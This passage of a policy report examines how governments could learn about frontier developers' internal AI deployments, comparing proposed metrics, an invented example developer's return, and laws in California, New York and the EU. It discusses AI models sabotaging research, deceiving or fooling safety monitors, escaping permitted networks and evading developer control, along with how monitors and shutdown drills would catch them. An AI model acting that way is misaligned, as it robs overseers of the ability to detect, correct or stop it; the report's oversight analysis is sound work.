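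Charnock and colleagues ask which uses the company prohibits, such as deploying code to production autonomously or changing the model's own weights. An agency would also need to know whether each prohibition is enforced by a technical barrier or only written in a handbook. None of the lists includes a direct question about which outside systems an internal agent can reach, such as a cloud provider's servers or a customer's network, although officials would need to know that first in an emergency.

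### What the model does, and for how long

A developer could truthfully answer the question about tasks with "coding" whether its model fixes the sales website or rewrites the software that monitors the model itself. The categories that Charnock and colleagues suggest are somewhat better because they separate work on training data and evaluations, where a bad model could do lasting damage to its successor, from general coding.

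Delaney and colleagues also ask about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run, how to divide computing between teams and whether to release a model. So do Chan and colleagues, who would survey the people involved in each decision about whether an AI system had generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. Decisions need separate questions because a model can have a large effect without doing much work. Suppose one company's model writes nearly all the code but has no part in decisions, while managers at another company accept whatever their model recommends about training runs. The second company may have given up more control, but a list of the tasks its model performs would not show this.

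Researchers answering the survey may understate the model's role to protect their reputations, and companies would first have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to the sign-off for major decisions, so that people answer while they still remember. They consider the results highly sensitive for companies but recommend reporting them confidentially to governments.

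Only Charnock and colleagues ask whether models generally work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. The answer gives a rough idea of how much could go wrong before anyone looked. But asking about the general case can miss unusually long sessions, even when they account for most of the unsupervised work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions in a week, of which 990 last five minutes and ten last three days. The typical session lasts five minutes, but the short sessions total about 83 hours and the long ones 720, so nearly 90% of the unsupervised work happens in the ten long sessions.

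The company's logs already contain the times, so the hard part is deciding what counts as steering. An engineer who glances at the screen every hour and presses "continue" has arguably steered the model, which would restart the count of time without steering. An agent that nobody steers may still have an automated monitor checking every step. An agency would learn more from the longest session and the total hours than from the typical session length.

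Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once and how long each has been running, but dropped both questions as lower priorities than tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking may be right for a public report on safety practices, but not for an agency planning how to shut a system down.

### How much computing goes to internal use

Developers track computing closely because it is expensive, so they can report on it more easily than on almost anything else here. The difficulty is choosing which quantities to compare. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of internal inference (the computing used to run trained models rather than train them) goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before the report. Their table compares internally deployed models with all others, while their text compares them with public models. Under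 their definition, a public model that writes training code is internally deployed, so a developer could count it in either group.

The proposed questions would also let companies answer in several units, including tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and hours of chip time. These can give quite different answers, so a company could choose whichever figure looked better. For example, if a large unreleased model produces 20% of the tokens but needs ten times as much chip time per token as the older models, it uses about 71% of the chip time.

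Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide all their computing between training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and serving customers. This would help an agency see whether internal use is growing faster than the business. If internal use doubles while customer use stays flat, AI systems are probably doing more of the research, whereas if both double, the company may simply have grown. But more efficient software could let a company automate more work with less computing, and reported internal use would then fall even though automation had increased.

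Money is easier to compare across companies. Chan and colleagues propose the capital share of AI R&D spending:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

If a company spends $7 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing, its capital share is 70%. If it then adds a $5 billion training run, the share rises to 80%, even though AI systems have not taken over any work from people. Delaney and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out training runs and comparing spending on inference for AI research with researchers' salaries. If an agency could get only one financial figure, it should choose this comparison.

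Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all the research while one human task, such as setting the research direction, still limited the pace. Automating that last task might make progress much faster but barely change any of these figures. They also acknowledge that many of their metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened.

### How much of the work people check

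Only one of the four priorities of Charnock and colleagues is a number, the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The training pipeline is the software and data a company uses to produce its next model. If the share reviewed fell from 95% to 60% in a year, that would be a clear sign that people were losing track of the work.

A steady 95% review rate would be much less informative. Companies can count anything from a quick look to a detailed audit as review, and they can combine a hundred small changes into one for a single person to approve. Some changes also matter more than others, and the unreviewed 5% might include the one that altered how the company rewards its model in training. Charnock and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking how changes are reviewed as well as what share are.

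Someone can also review code without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for automated accounts. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because cleaner code needs fewer comments, AI systems often write longer code, and frontier developers may work differently. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. A person still supervises and approves the output of work that Anthropic classes as led by its model Claude, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the person to understand it.

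Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so the share of AI output that people review measures only the easier part of oversight. Two of their other metrics would help. One uses software to track how researchers spend their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. Employees may object to the tracking, and it cannot measure how hard anyone is thinking. For the other, a company would record each defect in AI-generated work, when someone found it, how serious it was, and how closely people had reviewed the work beforehand. If reviewed code were as faulty as unreviewed code, the reviews would seem to be achieving little.

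Even that comparison could mislead, because companies presumably send their riskiest changes to their best reviewers, so reviewed changes could contain more defects even if the reviews worked well. Chan and colleagues say that this metric takes more effort than their other oversight metrics, and that people may not agree on what counts as a defect in a research paper.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, but wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they failed, work that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues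 object that the metrics of Chan and colleagues set no level at which someone must act, whereas a comprehension audit does. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to restrain a developer. An agency that only wants to prepare can use a trend without a threshold. It could also request figures on the share of work reviewed next quarter, while the audits need trained people inside the company.

### Monitoring, tests and the power to stop

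Charnock and colleagues ask which concerning behaviours the company looks for and what it would do if it saw them. The second question is more revealing. Most companies will be able to produce an impressive list of what they monitor, but a company that has never decided how to respond to an alarm will struggle to say what it would do. Delaney and colleagues ask how often the monitors run, who reads the results, what fraction of known bad behaviour an AI monitor flags, and how often it raises false alarms. The last two figures are hard to interpret separately, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all sabotage but be useless.

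Measuring how often safeguards catch an AI system's misbehavior requires someone to cause that misbehavior deliberately. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system, in a copy of the company's research environment, to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, then reporting the percentage of attempts that the safeguards caught. Delaney and colleagues propose also using models that the company has deliberately trained to sabotage or deceive, and testing all the safeguards together. Charnock and colleagues ask more generally how the company has stress-tested its safeguards, including whether it has tried to make the model consistently fool its monitors.

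The percentage of sabotage attempts that a monitor catches is more useful than a description of the monitor, but it depends on who made the attempts. A company can get 99% if its testers make little effort to evade the monitor. The result also covers only the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of, and a model may behave differently in a test environment. Chan and colleagues rate these experiments as fairly difficult, mainly because a realistic copy of the research environment is expensive to build. An agency should ask how much time the testers had and whether they knew how the monitor worked.

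Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial setting, but companies have to agree on what to count. Chan and colleagues would count attempts to subvert research, and for each one record how the company found it and whether the behaviour looked goal-directed or like a misunderstanding. Delaney and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold and would count any concerning autonomous behaviour, so that warning signs aren't missed. A company using this broader definition would report many more incidents. Under either definition, a rising count might mean that the model had become worse or that monitoring had improved.

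The lists are weakest on who can stop a deployment. Stix and colleagues propose a board with final authority over internal deployment, supported by a technical team. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside assessors. Software could lock out users who broke the rules. Charnock and colleagues ask about planned responses, and Delaney and colleagues ask who reads the monitors' output, but neither group asks who has the authority to switch the model off.

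Even a clear answer to that question could mislead. A board that meets monthly may have the authority to stop a model but be unable to use it overnight. The engineer on duty may have the password but be afraid to use it, particularly if stopping the model would ruin a week of expensive experiments. The fact that a board has never stopped anything doesn't prove much either. The best measure is probably a drill, in which someone gives the order without warning and the company times how long the last copy takes to stop. None of the lists includes a drill as a measure, though it would be much cheaper than most of the proposed experiments.

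### A worked example

Suppose a law required a one-page report each quarter, and a developer called Larkfield submitted the following. The company and its numbers are invented.

| Item | Larkfield's answer (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | L-5, unreleased |
| People who can send it requests | 1,400 |
| People who can fine-tune it | 60 |
| People who can copy its weights | 9 |
| People who can use the helpful-only version | 25 |
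| Staff flagged as possible insider risks | 0 |
| Main uses | Coding, experiments, training data, testing the next model |
| What agents may do without approval | Change experimental code; start training runs costing under $50,000 |
| Unsupervised sessions | Typically 40 minutes; longest 61 hours |
| Share of internal inference | 70% of chip time |
| Training-pipeline changes | 6,000, of which human experts reviewed 97% |
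| Expert reviewers | 30 |
| Defects by level of review | Not collected |
| AI monitor | Flags 95% of planted sabotage and 0.5% of harmless actions |
| Actions monitored per day | 400,000 |
| Alerts that staff read per day | 150 |
| Who can stop the model | Chief scientist or head of security; no drill yet |

An official can learn from this page that an unreleased model is helping to build and test its successor, and that at least one session ran from Friday evening to Monday morning. The official also knows which two people to call. That is enough to warn ministers and list further questions.

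Larkfield reports that 25 people can use the helpful-only version, but more people might be able to get an unrestricted model. The 60 who can fine-tune the model might be able to remove its safeguards, and so might the nine who can copy the weights. If the three groups overlap completely, 60 people could get an unrestricted model, and if they don't overlap at all, 94 could. The official should plan for a number in that range unless Larkfield can show that it checks what people do with fine-tuning.

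The monitor is a more serious concern. Half a percent of 400,000 actions is 2,000 false alarms a day, and staff read 150 alerts. Suppose L-5 makes one real attempt at sabotage. The monitor has a 95% chance of flagging it, but if staff choose alerts at random, they have about a 7.5% chance of reading that alert. The overall chance that a person sees the attempt that day is about 7%. Larkfield may do much better if its software puts the most suspicious alerts first or blocks flagged actions automatically. The return doesn't show whether it does either, so the official should ask.

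The 97% review rate means that 30 experts reviewed 5,820 changes in 13 weeks, or about 15 each per week. If each expert spends one day a week on reviews, a change gets roughly half an hour. That might be enough for a small correction but far too little for a new training method. If Larkfield reports 12,000 changes next quarter with the same 30 experts, the review rate could still be 97% even though the time per change had halved. The official also can't tell what the 180 unreviewed changes were, and they may well include urgent fixes made in the middle of a training run.

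Other answers give too little detail to be useful. A limit of $50,000 per training run doesn't stop an agent from starting twenty runs at $49,000 each, unless there is also a limit on the total. The 70% share of chip time can't show whether Larkfield's research is accelerating without the total and a figure for serving customers. The zero for flagged staff could mean that everyone is trustworthy or that nobody is checking. Larkfield is at least candid when it answers "Not collected", but Delaney and colleagues would require it to explain why the missing evidence would be uninformative, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They would also require it to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion that the model is safe.

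The official couldn't write a shutdown plan from this return because it doesn't show how many copies of L-5 are running, which data centres they are running in, or which outside systems they can reach. It also doesn't show what else would stop working if the chief scientist switched the model off.

Larkfield's numbers could also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find a report hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that could later contradict them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Their view is more convincing, since a written record deters a company only if someone is likely to check it. Some of Larkfield's answers would be fairly easy to check. An inspector could compare the headcounts with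 the access-control system, the session lengths with the logs, and the review rate with the history of the code, but would have to repeat the test to check the 95% catch rate.

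## What laws already require developers to tell governments

No current law would require Larkfield to file the one-page report in the example above. Developers must already give some information to officials in California and the European Union, and from the start of 2027 they must also give it to officials in New York and Illinois. Most of these duties concern the company's own assessment of its risks. A developer can usually meet them without saying how many people use an internal model or which systems that model can reach.

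### The abandoned federal scheme

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, once required companies to tell the US Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model did in safety tests. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report this information every quarter and include training runs planned for the next six months.

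The duty began with training, so officials would have learned about a model even if no customer ever used it, but they would have learned less about what employees did with it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Congress has not passed a replacement. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

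### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and uses the same computing threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in the online AI law collection AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report on internal use.

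The revenue test works poorly for internal deployment because a company earns little from a model it doesn't sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model far above the computing threshold and use it to develop its successor without having to report that work to California, unless it or an affiliate had large revenue from other sources. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while considering the bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September.

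The reports cover only "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
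- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition fits a model with hidden aims well enough, but it is a much worse fit for the other disaster Stix and colleagues describe, in which a few people misuse an obedient system. If an executive directs a model through a cyberattack and approves each step, the attack has human oversight and the model has not evaded anyone. The risk of such an attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it could do. A hidden loyalty or a sudden acceleration of AI research also falls outside it, unless it leads to one of the acts the definition lists.

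The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California may therefore learn very little about an unreleased model that a developer's staff use on a federal project.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models in-house. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where companies submit the summaries confidentially.

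SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain or how often the developer must carry out an assessment. Those details depend on the safety framework that the company must write and publish. The framework has to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and a company that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a breach is easier to detect when the framework promises a thorough assessment every month than when it promises one "as appropriate".

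Larkfield could probably comply by writing that it had assessed L-5, considered the risk acceptable given its monitoring, and planned no changes. The summary wouldn't have to mention the 61-hour session or the 2,000 false alarms a day. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could not claim that staff read every alert. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the law gives the office no express power to check the logs.

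An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of internal use. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers now send the confidential summaries instead, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

Confidentiality helps a preparedness agency because a company can describe a weakness to officials that it would redact from a public document. But it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the assessments and pointing out what is missing, which leaves that work to a few state employees. SB 53 expressly requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but has no such requirement for the summaries.

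The office also has limited freedom to share the summaries. It must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Kwon and Casper write that the office may send reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause they cite mentions only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. A federal agency that prepares for cyberattacks might therefore never see a summary, even if state officials found it alarming.

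### When an incident becomes reportable

Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
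- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the law would not require a report, at least until the thieves used the model. Yet theft is the failure that a government can do least to reverse, and the one where early notice would help it most. Legislators chose this wording deliberately, and according to the committee's analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

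Even the deception category is fairly narrow. It would not cover an agent that broke out of its permitted network without deceiving anyone. It also would not cover an agent that deceived its monitor without materially increasing catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether the risk materially increased.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That is fast enough to be useful, but the warning may go to people who know nothing about AI. A developer could apparently call the local police on the first day and still take up to 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, which receives its other reports.

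California's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The last item lets officials separate internal failures from failures of public products, but they would have to ask separately where copies of the model were running and what else depended on it. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, which National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says will begin by 1 January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may have to keep the summaries vague to avoid identifying anyone.

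### Employees who speak up, and fines for companies that don't

Companies write the reports themselves, so the people most likely to contradict a report are the company's own employees. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to address the problem. If the employee sues and shows that the employee's report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

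Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. That exception would be valuable if an executive were misusing a model.

However, the new protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who notices that a colleague has planted something strange in the data may not qualify. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of the law, but many worrying uses of an internal model would be legal. Amendments removed contractors from the new protections, although contractors can have privileged access too.

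Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit will probably influence companies more than the fine. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

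### New York's faster and more flexible law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. New York therefore doesn't require developers to report a theft of weights that injures nobody either. The two states differ mainly in how they collect and use information.

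| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of developers | None | Large frontier developers, at least every two years |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief |
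| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Sending summaries to other agencies | Not listed | Allowed |
| Further reporting duties by regulation | Not provided for | Office may consider them |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and may also start earlier. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. Suppose staff find strong evidence of a reportable deception in the logs on 1 March, and investigators confirm it on 20 March. The report would be due in New York by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when investigators confirmed it, which would give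 it until 4 April.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices in the state, its main owners, and three people who will answer officials' questions, but it doesn't list the company's models. Emergency planners would have someone to call, although the law doesn't require any of the three to be able to stop a model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by 1 January. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

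RAISE covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it would cover an internal model that employees use in a Manhattan office. A company could perhaps avoid the law by keeping the model from its New York staff until release, but that would be inconvenient, and the report it would avoid is short.

New York's provisions on sharing and regulations are probably more useful to a preparedness agency than the shorter deadline. The state's office can send summaries of internal use to other government bodies at its discretion, so a federal agency could receive information from New York that California's law doesn't clearly allow California to share. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask for headcounts, permissions or session lengths without a new statute,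 though a developer could challenge a demanding rule in court.

How well the office can use these powers will depend on its staff. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It named its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other staff in the department were already working on the law. Developers will pay its running costs. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' safety frameworks, and the attorney general has announced a unit for AI enforcement.

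Hochul is considering additions to the law, including a requirement for "kill switches", emergency mechanisms that would isolate or shut down a model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). An agency would then have reason to ask who could use the switch, which neither state's law currently requires developers to disclose.

### The European dispute over internal use

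The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. It imposes the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk. Unlike the American laws, the Act does not explicitly mention internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum by Matteo Pistillo, calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question but argues that the Act applies to most of it.

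Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the company's own use. If a developer gives a coding agent to its staff in Europe, it seems to have put the agent into service, even though no customer has it. But the duties on systemic risk apply to models, which are only one part of a system. For models, Article 2(1)(a) refers only to "placing on the market", so a developer that used a model only internally could argue that it had not placed the model on the market.

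Apollo Research responds by citing Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which states that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Internal models that do useful work nearly always meet this condition, because a model can't edit code or start a training run until someone has connected it to other software.

This argument is good, but its legal basis is weak because recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also contains an exception for a provider that uses its own model purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Overall, the recital probably supports coverage of frontier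 models.

A developer might also invoke Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. On a broad reading, this would cover everything before public release. Apollo Research argues, as do Kwon and Casper, that internal deployment puts a system into service, so the exclusion ends when staff start to rely on the system.

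Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This exempts less AI R&D automation than it first appears to, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, such as using a model to write training code for a commercial successor. Apollo Research uses EU chemicals law to show where the line might fall and suggests that a model built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies would be exempt. It also concedes that the European Commission could read "scientific" more broadly and include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. That reading would favour a developer with a huge automated research programme.

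Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, it requires some link to Europe, such as staff there who use the system or its output. A model that only engineers in San Francisco can use might not be covered. If they use it to build a product for European customers, one could argue that the product is output used in the EU, but the courts have not settled the point.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice must describe

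The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures for companies that sign it. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. This comes closer than either American law to requiring companies to report what an internal model does. Delaney and colleagues note that Measure 7.3 adds a description of security measures and that the Code's appendices list the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk. The appendices also require protection against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves.

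From Larkfield's answer to Measure 7.1, an official would learn that L-5 writes training data and tests the next model, but not necessarily how many people can change its weights. She might also learn this late, because the description is part of a report due when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models that stay internal, the AI Office mainly receives the safety framework, which describes the company's processes only at a high level.

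That conclusion fits poorly with the reading of Recital 97 that they support. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due at that point, not months later at public release. The AI Office would then learn about the model near the start of its private use. Otherwise it would learn at the end of that period, or never if the company doesn't release the model. A company that wants to delay the report has a respectable argument for doing so until the Commission or a court decides.

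The Code's incident rules are broader than California's. They apply throughout a model's life, and signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. The AI Office could therefore learn of stolen weights in cases where the developer would not have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The Code's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

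Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by demanding documents and information from their providers. An official could use this power to get most of Larkfield's page, including the numbers, if the Act covers the model and the official knows what to request.

### Illinois, Congress and the threat to state laws

Illinois's own law, SB 315, will take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to those of California and New York, plus independent audits of safety compliance. California had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 before it passed. If the Illinois audits extend to internal use, an auditor could, for example, compare the company's claims about monitoring with its logs, which an official reading a summary can't do.

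The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would go much further by requiring developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But Kwon and Casper find that a company could ignore a request without triggering the bill's main sanction if it kept the model to itself. That sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines "deploy" as making the model available outside the developer's custody. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

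Federal politicians have put more effort into limiting the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) identifies this order, a White House policy framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to limit state laws over the past year. None of these is a statute, so California's law remains in force and New York's is on course to start in January.

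Congress could override these state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 gives way to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because the bill refers to "new" obligations, existing duties might survive, but New York's office might lose its power to add questions by regulation, which is the most promising part of the New York law.

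On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, she had not published the full text. This approach would be much better for officials who want to see internal use, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. That is difficult if a federal law requires reports of a few kinds of incident within 24 hours and a state law requires reports of many kinds within 15 days.

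Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. It is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

If the federal government sets an equally strict standard for incident reports, the responsible offices in California and New York can accept compliance with it in place of their own. New York's law would then require the developer to send the state a copy of what it sends to the federal government. California's law would not, so its Office of Emergency Services might hear about incidents only if federal officials chose to tell it.

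### Where internal systems can still escape

Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules in January 2026 and identified three gaps. The rules don't make clear which internal uses they cover, they rely on occasional assessments of systems that change continuously, and they give officials powers that are useful only if the officials already know whom to ask.

California and New York both require a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which is the main reason their scope is unclear. The word could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing, or how much the company relies on the results. If ten researchers let an unreleased model run their experiments every weekend, the company could call this limited use because only ten people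 are involved, even though it would affect the next model far more than a thousand employees drafting emails would.

Kwon and Casper overstate the importance of the word "extensively" by treating it as the threshold that triggers regulation. The word appears only in the list of topics that the framework must address. The separate duty to send summaries covers internal use of any extent, so a developer could not avoid it by arguing that few people used the model. The developer might instead argue that the work was still development or testing, because neither law defines "internal use". But neither law limits the phrase to unreleased models, so both avoid the problem with the word "exclusively" that Charnock and colleagues identified.

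Fixed reporting dates cause more trouble in practice. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more. The company sets, in its own framework, how much it can modify a model before it must make a new disclosure. If it has treated each change as minor, officials hear nothing until the next quarterly summary, which may describe the system only briefly.

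The European Code handles this somewhat better because it ties updates to events, such as giving a model new tools or more computing power to run on. But the provider still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier argument that the model is safe. A series of small changes may never trigger an update, even if their combined effect would materially undermine that argument.

The filing deadlines also make the summaries nearly useless as warnings. New York's current guidance, as described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to file. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If this timetable had applied, the summary for that quarter would have been due on 30 April, 65 days after staff got the model and 23 days after Anthropic announced it publicly. The summary might still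 have helped by describing safeguards that Anthropic hadn't published.

The remaining gap is in knowing which companies to ask, which Kwon and Casper describe as a circular problem. To show that a law applies to a company, a regulator needs to know how much computing the company used and what its systems can do. But the regulator can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the clearest example, because it would let officials request almost anything from a covered developer but give them no way to find out which developers were covered.

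This is a little exaggerated as a description of companies. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes so many chips and so much money that officials can name most of the developers without help, and New York's register will list the rest if they operate there. Finding individual models is much harder. An official may know OpenAI's address, its owners and the phone numbers of three employees without knowing that the company has given its staff a new model.

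The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This notice could reveal an unreleased model early, but only if the provider accepts that the Act applies to models it hasn't yet put on the market.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to announce a new internal model when staff start using it. If Larkfield assessed an older model in March and gave L-5 to its employees in April, the summary it sent officials in April could describe the older model accurately and give them no reason to ask about L-5.

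## What developers' own reports reveal about internal use

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. An official who had never received a notice about a model like L-5 could have read about real ones there. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and SiliconANGLE reports that the company uses it heavily. No law required this public disclosure, but Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety framework.

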